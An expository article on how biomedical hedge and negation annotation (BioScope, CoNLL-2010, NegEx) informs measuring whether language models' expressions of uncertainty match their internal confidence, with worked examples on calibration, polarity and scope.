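# What biomedical hedging research teaches about honest uncertainty expression in language models

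## Hedges, negation and what makes a stated doubt honest

A hedge is a word or phrase that shows a writer is not fully committed to a claim, such as "may", "suggests", "probably" or "cannot be excluded". Scientists hedge often because much of what they report is provisional, and linguists have studied how and why they do it since the 1990s. From 2004 on, annotators marked hedges by hand in thousands of biomedical sentences so that programs could learn to recognise them.

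Language models also hedge, and researchers now study whether a model's "probably" matches its confidence. To do this, they have to find the hedge, decide which claim it covers and whose doubt it expresses, and judge how strong it is, just as the biomedical annotators had to.

### The parts of a hedged sentence

The claim "protein P activates gene G in liver cells" is an invented example from molecular biology, where "activates" means "switches on". An author could express this claim or its opposite in a paper in at least five ways.

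| Status of the claim | Sentence | Marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Protein P activates gene G in liver cells. | none |
| Shown | We show that protein P activates gene G in liver cells. | "show" |
| Suggested | These results suggest that protein P activates gene G in liver cells. | "suggest" |
| Possible | Protein P may activate gene G in liver cells. | "may" |
| Denied | Protein P does not activate gene G in liver cells. | "not" |

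A cue is the smallest word or phrase that expresses a hedge or a negation, such as "suggest", "may" or "not". Papers on language models often call it an "epistemic marker". The scope of a cue is the stretch of text, or the set of claims, that it affects. In "Protein P activates gene G and may activate gene H", the scope of "may" is only the claim about gene H, so a reader who doubts both claims has misread the sentence.

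Linguists use the term epistemic modality for language that expresses how certain a speaker is that something is true. Lingard (2020), in *The academic hedge Part I*, a writing guide for medical researchers, ranks versions of one sentence from "It may be true that" through "It is probably true that" to "It is certainly true that". The unmarked sentence, which has no such phrase, ranks as stronger than even the "certainly" version. Lingard's reason is that an unmarked sentence presents its content as common knowledge, whereas naming a source, even a good one, presents it as somebody's claim. "We show" therefore ranks slightly below the unmarked sentence. For the same reason, a model that answers without such markers sounds fully confident by default.

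Negation differs from doubt because a plain denial expresses as much certainty as a plain assertion. Only the polarity, whether the sentence affirms or denies the claim, changes. *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty* (Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues, 2012) draws the distinction by whether the reader is sure the claim is true, sure it is not true, or unable to be certain either way. A sentence can be both negated and hedged, as in "Protein P may not activate gene G."

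Hedges and negation also interact in ways that simple programs can misread. In *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008) collected words of strong certainty, such as "know", "prove" and "clear", which they call "unhedgers". These words usually indicate that a claim is not hedged, but they suggest a hedge when negated. For example, "Protein P is not known to activate gene G" contains "not" but does not deny that the protein activates the gene.

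Annotators of biomedical text usually label a statement as speculation when a hedge leaves its truth open. Szarvas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of statement that this label can group together. "It may be raining" expresses the speaker's uncertainty about the rain. "We examined the role of NF-kappa B in protein activation" also leaves a claim open, but it expresses no view on how probable the claim is. The same is true of conditionals. When hedges are converted into numbers, sentences of this second kind provide no basis for assigning a probability, including 0.5.

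### What scientists do with hedges

Lakoff (1972) gave linguists the term "hedge" in *Hedges*. In the journal version, Lakoff (1973) applies it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking". These words concern how well a thing fits a category rather than doubt. For Lakoff, "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or very close to it, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without question.

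Lakoff described this using fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. A man of five feet eleven might be tall to degree 0.8, which would make "he is not tall" true to degree 0.2 (1 minus 0.8). These degrees measure how well "tall" fits the man, not anyone's uncertainty, although they look like probabilities. Someone who has just measured him knows his height, and "tall" still fits him only to a degree. By contrast, a confidence of 0.8 that he is over six feet would describe the guesser's uncertainty, which measuring him would remove.

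Later linguists extended the word "hedge" to cover expressions of doubt. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines hedging as any means of indicating either a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second half of this definition means that even a fully convinced writer can hedge.

Hyland finds that hedges in research articles serve three purposes. First, they let a writer state a claim precisely. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y" because that is all that is known. Second, they protect the writer's reputation in case the claim turns out to be false. Writers who want this protection often leave themselves out of the sentence, with phrases such as "it seems that" or "the model implies". Third, they leave room for the reader to disagree. Writing "we suggest that" presents a claim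 as one possible position and lets colleagues help decide whether it stands, which a flat assertion does not.

Only the precise use of hedges expresses how confident the writer is. A writer can also hedge to protect a reputation or defer to colleagues, however certain they are. One sociologist Hyland interviewed described doing the reverse, sounding committed "even when I'm uncertain". Lingard discusses a published paper that opens by saying that being a medical student "may be" stressful. The rest of the paragraph gives no hint of a debate about this, and Lingard suspects the writers were simply adopting the cautious tone that readers expect of science.

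Hyland's counts support the same conclusion. In 56 articles from eight disciplines, hedges averaged 14.6 per 1,000 words, or about 85 per paper. Marketing had 20.0 per 1,000 words, philosophy 18.5, biology 13.6 and physics 9.6. Hyland attributes much of the gap to readership, arguing that physicists can take more for granted because they write for a small group that shares their methods and background. Physicists may well also have firmer results than marketing researchers. Hedging varies by genre too, and research articles in three disciplines contained almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks. In *Writing without conviction?* (1996), an earlier study of 26 molecular biology articles, Hyland argued that fully understanding scientific hedging requires considering its social and institutional setting.

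Hedges can still express real doubt. Small samples and imperfect measurements give authors reason both to be less sure and to protect themselves from criticism, and Hyland concedes that these functions overlap so much that it is often impossible to identify a single motive. Researchers also cannot establish from word counts and interviews what authors privately believed about each claim, so the share of scientific hedges that report real doubt is unknown. This is a problem for language models because they learn to write from human text, in which the same "may" can express doubt, caution or courtesy.

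### Why text mining took hedges up

Biomedical text mining uses programs to collect facts from research papers and medical records. A simple program looks for two names with a verb between them. If it finds "protein P", "activates" and "gene G", it stores the activation as a fact. It would make the same entry for the sentences in the table where the activation is known, shown, suggested or possible, and a program that ignores negation would make it for the denied one too. Because the entry omits the "may", a researcher who later queries the database gets a guess back as a finding.

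Kilicoglu and Bergler observed in 2008 that most text-processing systems still ignored hedging. They also showed why a list of hedging words is a poor way to detect it. In one of their examples, each empty cell in a table "indicates" that the researchers did not use a certain query, which simply explains how to read the table. In another, the absence of a protein from certain cells "indicates" that a gene is required for signalling. Here the same verb marks an inference that might be wrong.

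Szarvas and colleagues say a program can either ignore a hedged claim or store it apart from the facts, depending on the task. Ignoring hedged claims in hospital records would be a mistake, since a clinician may want to sort patients into those who definitely have an illness, those who probably have it and those who do not. Needs like these led to corpora such as BioScope, in which annotators marked hedges and negations together with their scope.

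The quality of a corpus is limited by how well its annotators agree, which researchers report in two main ways. Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 sentences as speculative or not. Anna marks 20 as speculative and Ben marks 25, with 15 in common. Neither marks the other 70, so they agree on 85 of the 100 sentences.

That figure overstates how well they agree, because most sentences are not speculative and two people labelling at random would often agree. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. With Anna marking 20% of sentences and Ben 25%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

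The F-score leaves out the sentences that neither person marked. If Anna's labels are the reference, Ben's precision, the share of his marks that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60, and his recall, the share of Anna's marks that he found, is 15/20 = 0.75. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Researchers also use it to score a program against human labels. It suits tasks such as marking cues or scopes, where there is no sensible way to count the stretches of text that nobody marked.

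Readers can agree very closely on whether a sentence is speculative. Kilicoglu and Bergler cite a kappa of 0.93 for a test set of 1,537 sentences from fruit-fly papers, 380 of them speculative. Such agreement shows that readers interpret the wording alike, but it is not evidence that the writers felt the doubt they expressed.

### Honest and wrong, right and dishonest

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a language model answers a question. Stated confidence is how confident the sentence sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1; several papers call it "decisiveness". Internal confidence is an estimate, on the same scale, of how sure the model is of the claim. Researchers derive it from the model's behaviour or computations, not from its choice of hedge. Accuracy is whether the claim is true or, over many claims, the share that are true.

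Suppose a patient asks a model whether grapefruit juice affects a certain drug, and the model answers, "Grapefruit juice probably does not affect this drug." Readers take "probably" to mean a probability of about 0.7. Researchers ask the model the same question 100 times, and it denies an effect in 70 of its answers, so they estimate its internal confidence at 0.7 too. If the juice does affect the drug, the answer is wrong and could harm the patient, but it is honest because the words conveyed as much doubt as the model had.

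An answer is "honest" here if its wording matches the model's internal confidence, and calling it "dishonest" doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Suppose the model's confidence is still 0.7, but it writes "definitely" instead of "probably", and the juice turns out to have no effect. The answer happens to be right, but it is dishonest because it gives the patient more certainty than the model has. A model can also be dishonest by being too cautious. If it denies an effect in 99 of 100 answers and still writes that the juice "might not" affect the drug, it understates its confidence, much as Hyland's authors do when they hedge to protect themselves.

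This match between stated and internal confidence is called faithful calibration. Factual calibration is the agreement between confidence, stated or internal, and how often the claims are true. A single answer cannot establish factual calibration, because claims made with a confidence of 0.7 should be false three times in ten.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without matching its internal confidence, and vice versa. Suppose a model puts "probably" into all of its 100 answers and is right in 70 of them. If "probably" means 70%, its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average. But if its internal confidence was 0.95 for half of the answers and 0.45 for the other half, "probably" misstated its confidence in every one of them. Users could not tell the two groups apart, although the model had the information to separate them. The opposite failure is a model with an internal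 confidence of 0.9 that writes "almost certainly" and is right half the time. Its words match its internal confidence, but that confidence is far too high, and rewording could bring the answers closer to the model's accuracy only by making them less faithful to its internal confidence.

Annotators of biomedical papers had only the text, so their corpora record the writers' stated confidence but not their internal confidence. Researchers can estimate a language model's internal confidence by repeating the question or examining the computation behind the answer, and formulas exist for scoring how well the model's hedges match that estimate. However, the estimate may be poor, so a bad score doesn't necessarily mean the hedges are wrong.

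### What developers ask of their models

Some developers now address doubt in their published guidelines for how models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its guidelines in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value covers truthfulness about a model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty.

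Read literally, truthfulness about uncertainty requires faithful calibration, meaning that a model's hedges match its own doubt. A wrong answer with a fitting hedge meets this standard. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an earlier version of the Model Spec had the heading "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. A model could comply with that heading, taken alone, by hedging everything it writes, but truthfulness also rules out hedging claims the model is sure of.

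The change of wording may matter little in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new document close to the old one in both philosophy and effect. Mowshowitz also contrasts its rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), cites a Reuters report in which OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the updated Spec and that it is still exploring training methods to close the gap.

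## Finding hedges and negations in text

To check whether a model's hedges match its uncertainty, researchers first have to find the hedges, and mistakes at this step distort every later measurement. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with no hedge and 40 with "probably". If an unhedged answer counts as a stated confidence of 1 and "probably" as 0.7, the average is 0.88. A detector that misses 24 of the 40 hedges counts those answers as unhedged, which raises the average to about 0.95 and makes the answers seem more confident than they were.

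### How annotators built BioScope

*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) presented the first corpus with both hedging and negation cues marked by hand, along with the scope of each cue. Its 20,924 sentences come from radiology reports, abstracts of biology papers and a few full papers.

| | Radiology reports | Abstracts | Full papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 1,954 | 1,273 | 9 |
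| Sentences | 6,383 | 11,871 | 2,670 |
| Sentences with a hedge | 13.4% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Sentences with a negation | 13.6% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Agreement on hedge cues (F-score, out of 100) | 84.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Agreement on negation cues (F-score, out of 100) | 90.7 | 91.5 | 79.4 |

Two linguists annotated the texts separately and could not discuss the work with each other. They could take problems to a chief linguist, who had written the guidelines and revised them several times as new difficulties came up. Once both had finished a part of the corpus, the chief linguist settled their disagreements.

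The annotators marked the smallest unit that hedges or negates. In "most likely reflects airways disease" they marked only "likely", because it hedges without "most". They marked two cues in "may indicate", since each word can hedge alone. The phrase "raises the question of" counts as one cue because neither "raises" nor "question" hedges by itself. This rule makes cues easy to count, but it leaves out words that affect a hedge's strength, so anyone who wants to score "most likely" above "likely" has to add "most" back to the cue. For scope, the annotators did the opposite and marked the longest possible stretch of text.

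Although every question leaves something open, the annotators marked questions only if they contained a hedging word. They also marked hedges in sentences with no biomedical content. The labels therefore record how a sentence is worded, regardless of its topic.

The agreement figures in the table compare the two linguists with each other. They agreed less often on hedges than on negations, which Vincze and colleagues attribute to the larger number of possible hedge cues and to how often those words are used without hedging. The low figure for negation in full papers is based on only nine papers, with 389 negation cues in total, so a few difficult papers could account for it.

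Experience also mattered. The linguist who was used to analysing scientific text scored 90.8 against the final labels for hedge cues in full papers, and the other scored 81.5. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the chief linguist accepted every label on which the two already agreed. To check those labels, the team took 200 examples from each text type where the two had agreed and compared them with the chief linguist's own annotation. The hedge cues matched in 99.6% of cases, so nearly all the doubtful labels were among those the two linguists had disputed.

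### Why word lists fail

Searching for hedging words can wrongly mark many uses as hedges, because the same word may be a hedge much more often in one kind of text than in another. In BioScope, "or" is a hedge in 98.08% of its uses in clinical text, where it usually separates possible diagnoses, as in "viral or reactive airways disease", but in only 8.85% of its uses in the abstracts.

Many other candidate words have a second meaning that expresses no doubt. Examples are "indicates" in the table caption from Section 1 and "appear" in a BioScope sentence about fruit-fly larvae that appear two days after their siblings. Even "may" does not always express doubt. In *The Language of Bioscience*, Light, Qiu and Srinivasan (2004) quote a sentence saying that a protein's activity in certain tumours "may either be lower or higher" than in healthy tissue. They read it as a definite statement that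 both cases occur.

Light and colleagues also ran one of the first tests of a word list. They labelled sentences from research abstracts on gene regulation, Crohn's disease and turmeric. In the abstracts they labelled in full, about 11% of sentences were speculative. While reading the gene regulation abstracts, Light noted 14 strings that seemed to signal speculation, including "suggest", "likely", "may", "putative" and "possibl", which covers both "possible" and "possibly". Their detector flags any sentence that contains one of these strings. They compared it with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns from labelled sentences how much weight to give each word.

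On the fully labelled abstracts, the strings had a precision of 55% and a recall of 79%, against 84% and 39% for the trained classifier. The strings found about twice as many of the speculative sentences, but nearly half of the sentences they flagged were not speculative. Their F-score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65, against 53 for the classifier.

The accuracy figures, 95% for the strings and 92% for the classifier, are harder to compare. Light and colleagues left the gene regulation abstracts out of the strings' test because the strings came from those abstracts. By their counts, that left 738 sentences, only 48 of them speculative. A program that never flagged anything would have labeled 93.5% of those sentences correctly.

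The same 14 strings did worse when Kilicoglu and Bergler ran them on other text. Recall fell to 40% on full papers about fruit flies and to 52% on bioinformatics papers. Full papers contain more kinds of hedges than a list drawn from a hundred abstracts could cover.

Kilicoglu and Bergler's system uses a dictionary of 190 entries and some grammatical rules. It gives each hedging word a weight from 1 to 5, then adjusts the weight according to the construction around the word. "Appear" starts at 4. In "mutations appear to affect fitness" it gains a point because "to" and a verb follow. In a sentence saying that "gaps appeared between" two structures in a fly's eye, it loses a point because no such verb follows. The system adds up the weights in a sentence and flags it as speculative if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it reached an F-score of 0.85 on the fruit-fly papers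 and 0.82 on the bioinformatics papers.

These adjustments were sometimes too small. "Appeared" in the sense of "came into view" still scored 3, and Kilicoglu and Bergler concluded that the word should score 0 unless "to" or "that" follows. Their system also wrongly flagged as hedged a statement that "we could not find any" matching gene sequences, where "could" refers to ability. It missed "little was known" because its grammar rules covered "not known" but did not treat "little" as a negative. It also missed "suggestive", although "suggest" was in its dictionary.

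A longer list of hedge cues raises recall but still flags many sentences that are not speculative. In *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks*, Dixit (2026) split BioScope's sentences 70/30, collected every phrase that annotators had marked as a hedge cue in the larger part, and searched for those phrases in the smaller part. Recall was 98.5%, but precision was 46.8%, so more than half of the flagged sentences were not speculative. Dixit attributes the false positives to words such as "or", whose meaning depends on context. The method was 80.5% accurate, while a program that flagged nothing would be right for about 82% of BioScope's biology sentences.

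Classifiers trained on the same sentences did much better than the plain list, which had an F-score of 0.635. One that used single words reached 0.871, and adding pairs of neighbouring words raised it to 0.881. A neural network that builds up a sentence's meaning along its grammatical structure reached 0.885. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how much each word counts, while word order and grammar added little.

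### The CoNLL-2010 task and later systems

In 2010 the organisers of CoNLL, an annual conference on computational linguistics, ran a public competition in hedge detection. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of 23 teams. In the sentence task, programs had to label each sentence as certain or uncertain. A sentence counted as uncertain if annotators had marked at least one cue in it. One half of the task used biology papers and the other used Wikipedia.

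For biology, teams trained their programs on 14,541 BioScope sentences and tested them on 5,003 sentences from 15 new articles. Of those test sentences, 790 were uncertain. The best F-score was 86.4. For Wikipedia, teams trained on 11,111 sentences and tested on 9,634, and the best F-score was 60.2. The team that won on biology scored only 55.0 on Wikipedia, so the gap between the two top scores came mainly from the material.

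The two halves also defined uncertainty differently. On Wikipedia, the annotators marked what editors there call "weasel words", which make a claim sound important while leaving it vague or unsupported. "Some people claim" is typical, but "widely", "excellent" and "one of the largest" can also count. Calling a building "one of the largest" is vague or promotional, but it doesn't express doubt. The lower score partly reflects this broader, less regular category, so it does not show that doubt is harder to recognise on Wikipedia than in biologists' writing.

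A program can correctly label a sentence as uncertain even if it picks the wrong word as the cue. When Farkas and colleagues required the exact cue, the best scores were 81.3 for biology and 36.5 for Wikipedia. The biology score is slightly higher than the agreement between BioScope's two linguists, which was 79.1 on abstracts and 77.6 on papers. The comparison is loose, because the test articles were new and the chief linguist had already settled the disputed labels. But it suggests that the best programs of 2010 were close to the limit set by human agreement on biology text.

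Later scores fit that reading. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) raised the best Wikipedia score they knew of from 67.5 to 70.2 with a small neural network. They identified this network as their best only after running all their models on the test sentences, and the design they had picked beforehand scored 69.7. For the biology data, they cite a best score of 86.2, no higher than the winning score in 2010. RoBERTa, a much larger network already trained on general text, reached only 60.3 on their Wikipedia development sentences before it began to memorise the small training set.

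There seems to be no published CoNLL-2010 score for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is a 2024 study of speech, *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*. Paige, Soubki and colleagues hand-labelled the hedges in transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory. A second coder labelled a tenth of the transcripts and agreed almost perfectly with the first (kappa 0.985). The team then tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, against BERT, a far smaller model from 2018 that they trained on the labelled transcripts.

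| Detector | Precision | Recall | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on the transcripts | 0.883 | 0.934 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o, with three worked examples | 0.613 | 0.848 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o, without them | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.536 |

Given worked examples, GPT-4o found 85% of the hedges, but nearly four in ten of the words it marked were not hedges under the coding scheme. The scheme is unusual in that it includes some uses of "like", "just" and "you know", vague stand-ins such as "thing", and made-up words such as "circley". BERT could learn these conventions from thousands of labelled lines, whereas GPT-4o had to infer them from a prompt. Three examples raised GPT-4o's F-score by 0.18, which suggests that many of its errors came from too little information about the scheme. Paige and colleagues also used the detectors' errors to find and correct mistakes in the human labels.

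GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so its score is little evidence of what they could do. But any model, however capable, must be told what counts as a hedge, because human schemes disagree with one another. "Just" is a cue in Paige's transcripts and "excellent" is one in the Wikipedia data, but neither belongs in a count of how often a medical chatbot expresses doubt.

### Negative words that deny, hedge or do neither

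Negation looks easier to detect than hedging because it relies on fewer words. Doctors' notes contain many negations because they record what a patient does not have, and programs that detect them existed before BioScope. The best known is NegEx, published by Chapman and colleagues in 2001. It uses regular expressions (fixed search patterns) to find phrases that signal negation, then marks the medical terms they negate. In "no sign of pneumonia", for example, such a program would find the negative phrase and record pneumonia as absent. According to Vincze and colleagues, this simple method identifies a large part of the negated findings in hospital discharge summaries.

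Other early systems differed mainly in how they linked the negative word to the right finding. Negfinder used no grammatical analysis and worked reliably when the negative word was close to the finding. Huang and Lowe combined search patterns with grammatical analysis, which let their program link a negative word to a finding some distance away in a radiology report. Elkin and colleagues used a second list, of words that mark where a negation stops applying.

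All of these approaches start from a negative word, but a negative word does not always negate something. The sentences below, mostly from BioScope, show the main cases.

| Sentence | Denies the claim? | Hedges the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mildly hyperinflated lungs without focal opacity." | yes | no |
| "A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded." | no | yes |
| "Repression did not seem to involve another factor." | yes | yes |
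| Signalling in one kind of cell is "not always" the same as in another. | no | no |
| "Little was known" about the role of certain RNAs. | no | yes |

Misreading the second sentence poses the greatest risk to a patient. The radiologist means that adenopathy, an enlargement of the lymph nodes, may be present. If a program treats "cannot" as a negation and records adenopathy as absent, the record will be falsely reassuring. BioScope's annotators marked "cannot be" and "excluded" together as a hedge cue and marked no negation.

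In the fourth sentence, "not always" means "sometimes". The annotators treated the sentence as a positive statement because it asserts that the signalling is the same in some cases and differs in others. But someone checking the claim "the signalling is always the same" would reasonably count the sentence as a denial. The right label depends on which claim is being checked, and BioScope settled this by using a single criterion, whether the sentence states that something does not exist.

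The last example comes from Kilicoglu and Bergler's fruit-fly papers, whose annotators counted admissions of ignorance as speculative. Hedging and negation share much of their vocabulary in such sentences, so a program that detects them separately, with a word list for each, will often misidentify both. It is safer to identify the whole phrase first ("cannot be excluded", "not known to", "not always") and then decide how it affects the claim.

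### Fixing polarity before scoring confidence

Some hedges also contain a denial, which causes problems when they are converted to numbers. "Grapefruit juice is unlikely to affect this drug" implies a probability of about 0.2 that the juice affects the drug, and so about 0.8 that it doesn't. A reader may call the sentence doubtful or fairly confident, depending on which claim they have in mind.

Suppose the model denies an effect in 80 of 100 repeated answers, so its internal confidence in "no effect" is 0.8. A hedge that expresses 0.2 confidence in an effect matches this exactly. But a scorer that compares 0.2 directly with 0.8 reports a gap of 0.6 and counts a faithful answer as a bad one. To avoid this, the scorer has to fix the polarity first by choosing one claim, either "there is an effect" or "there is no effect", and expressing both numbers as confidence in that claim.

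Current methods do not always take this step. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had a judge model (a language model that labels or rates another model's text) score how assertive sentences sound. Its instructions reserve scores near 0 for hesitant or non-committal language and scores near 1 for language that leaves no room for doubt. To check the judge, they compared its average scores for 16 common phrases with the probabilities that survey respondents had assigned to them. Five of the phrases show the problem.

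| Phrase | Judge's average assertiveness score | Median probability in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "almost no chance" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "about even" | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| "likely" | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "almost certain" | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Liu and Cohan take the close match as evidence that the judge interprets hedges as people do. The match is real, but the survey respondents rated how probable each phrase makes an event, not how confident the speaker sounds. The two ratings would agree for "likely" but not for "almost no chance", which scores 0.03 even though somebody who says there is almost no chance of rain sounds confident. A confidence scale should give its lowest score to "about even", which is in the middle of this scale.

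One of the worked examples in the judge's instructions has the same fault. It gives a rating of 0.129 to a sentence saying there is little chance that anyone other than the Peruvian novelist José María Arguedas directed *Mata*, even though the sentence strongly favours Arguedas as the answer.

Liu and Cohan estimate internal confidence by drawing 20 more answers from the model and asking a judge whether each is consistent with the original sentence, including any denial in it. If a model writes that there is almost no chance a certain author was born in Paris, and all 20 answers name other cities, its internal confidence is 1. Comparing that with a stated confidence of 0.03 would make a nearly perfect answer look like an extreme failure.

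The distortion is probably small in Liu and Cohan's study. Most of its questions call for a name, a fact or a choice among options, which models usually state affirmatively, and its central measure, the average internal confidence for each marker, doesn't use the assertiveness scores. The distortion would matter more for medical questions, where the answer is often "no". About one in seven sentences in BioScope's radiology reports contains a negation, so a model that summarised such reports faithfully would write many denials, some of them hedged.

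Some phrases have no clear polarity. "It is unclear whether the juice affects this drug" favours neither answer, and "the juice is not known to affect this drug" may mean that studies found no effect or that nobody has looked. A scorer that counts such sentences as a yes or a no attributes a position to the model that it did not state, so it is better to put them in a separate group.

### Detecting hedges in text written by models

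Researchers detect hedges in language models' output with the same kinds of tools that biomedical text mining used: fixed patterns, trained classifiers and, more recently, judge models.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, used fixed patterns to find hedges. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question, and someone has to screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for this screening and asked it for a decision, a confidence level and a reason. If the model reported low or medium confidence, or its reason contained one of ten expressions, the program asked it to reconsider with extra information from another classifier. The ten expressions were "might", "unclear", "borderline", "uncertain", "not sure", "ambiguous",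 "possibly", "could be", "difficult to determine" and "hard to say".

The program sent back 22.2% of the records on average, ranging from 6.5% in a review of ADHD drugs to 32.7% in a review of anti-inflammatory painkillers. The model never changed its decision. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha call this decisive evidence that current models cannot use their own expressions of doubt to decide which cases need a second look.

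The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The ten expressions leave out "may", "likely", "probably", "suggests" and "appears", which are among the most common hedges in scientific English. They would also match "the eligibility criteria are not ambiguous", which expresses no doubt. When the program could not read the model's answer, it recorded an exclusion with medium confidence, which also triggers the second round, so a formatting error could be counted as doubt. Without human labels for comparison, nobody knows what share of the 22.2% were really hedged or how many hedged answers were missed. The result shows only that asking this model again did not change its answers. A researcher could test whether its hedges marked the harder cases by comparing error rates in hedged and unhedged answers.

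A trained classifier can take context into account. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of BERT that labels each word in explanations written by language models, after training on types of uncertainty associated with the CoNLL-2010 task. One label marks conditionals, which don't give a probability, so counting all the labels would overstate how much doubt the models express. Such a classifier also reproduces patterns from the human text it was trained on. Light's strings performed worse on full papers than on abstracts, which is a reason to retest any detector on the text it will process.

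Liu and Cohan instead used a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model from Google. They prompted it to list the hedging expressions in a sentence and gave it about twenty worked examples. They also instructed it to leave out anything tied to the subject matter, so that each expression could fit a sentence on any topic. A second prompt merges variants such as "possible" and "possibly" but keeps "probably" and "possibly" apart. The judge's precision was 0.97 and its recall was 1.0 on 300 samples that Liu and Cohan labelled by hand.

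These figures are much higher than the 81.3 that the best program scored for exact cues in the 2010 biology task, but the judge had easier material. Liu and Cohan told the models they studied to answer in one to three short sentences with at most one hedge in each, which produces plain expressions such as "I think" and "it is likely that". Long biology sentences with an ambiguous "or" are rare in such answers. The sample of 300 is also modest. Even if every item contained a hedge and the judge missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%.

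The prompt's definition of a hedge also differs from BioScope's in ways that affect the counts. It includes expressions of certainty, such as "it's clear that" and "I know for a fact", which BioScope's annotators would not have marked as speculation. It excludes "most biographical accounts indicate" because the phrase is too specific to one kind of question. Yet the phrase describes what a model's sources support, and a reader could well take it as less than a flat assertion. Liu and Cohan's analysis puts a sentence with no extracted marker in the group of unhedged answers, so each decision about what to skip changes that group.

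For short answers, a judge model checked against human labels is the better choice, but fixed patterns remain useful where cost matters or every step has to be reproducible. Neither method is enough to determine polarity. Liu and Cohan's hand check measured whether the judge found the right expressions but did not separately test whether it interpreted negated sentences correctly. Extraction also removes some of the evidence for polarity, because it lists the expressions without the surrounding words. In the sentence about Arguedas, "little chance" supports him as the answer only because "anyone other than" follows it, so a scorer needs the full sentence.

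## Working out which claims a hedge covers

A sentence that contains a hedge can also contain a plain finding. An example from Farkas and colleagues begins with a reported finding, that the protein IL-1 has a role in the development of certain immune cells. Its main clause leaves open whether treatments aimed at IL-1 would affect a second protein in rheumatoid arthritis. A program that labels the whole sentence as uncertain loses the reported finding. To keep it, the program has to identify the scope of the hedge, which here begins at "whether".

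### BioScope's rules for marking scope

BioScope's annotators started from the hedge cue, which always belongs to its own scope, and extended the scope to the largest grammatical unit the hedge could affect. How far it extended depended on the type of cue and the construction around it. They chose the largest unit so that a program could delete the marked words and usually treat the rest of the sentence as fact.

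| Type of cue | Extent of the scope | Example, with the scope in bold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb or auxiliary | From the cue to the end of its clause | These findings that **may be from an acute pneumonia** include minimal bronchiectasis. |
| Adjective before a noun | The noun phrase that follows | The patient had **possible pyelonephritis** with elevated fever. |
| Adjective after "is" | The whole sentence | **Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible.** |
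| "Or" | Everything it joins | Symptoms may include **fever, cough or itches**. |
| Passive verb | The clause, including its subject | **A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded.** |
| "Seem", "appear" and similar verbs | The clause, including its subject | **The treatment seems to be successful.** |

The two examples with "possible" show how much the word's scope depends on its position. In the first, the kidney infection is in doubt but the fever is outside the scope, so a program can record the fever as fact. In the second, the scope covers the whole sentence, including "however", which expresses no doubt. BioScope's scopes are unbroken stretches of text, so leaving "however" out would have separated the cue from the lung problem it hedges.

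With ordinary verbs, the subject stays outside the scope. In the first example, the findings are visible on the X-ray whatever caused them, and only the link to pneumonia is in doubt. A scope is therefore often not a complete claim. In "Protein P may activate gene G", the annotators would mark "may activate gene G", so "Protein P" has to be added back to get the full doubtful claim.

Passive sentences are an exception because their grammatical subject is really the object of the verb. The radiologist cannot exclude the adenopathy, so the adenopathy has to be inside the scope. The rule for "seem" has a similar purpose. "It seems that the treatment is successful" and "The treatment seems to be successful" express the same doubt, but the ordinary verb rule would leave the treatment outside the scope in the second sentence.

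When a sentence has several cues, each gets its own scope, and one scope can sit inside another. In "may indicate early reactive airways disease", the scope of "may" is the whole phrase, which contains the scope of "indicate". The data for the CoNLL-2010 competition contained 1,058 such nested scopes. Sometimes the usual rules would have made two scopes overlap awkwardly. In "Repression did not seem to involve another factor", "seem" covers the whole sentence, but "not" would normally cover only the words from "not" onwards, so the annotators extended the scope of "not" to match.

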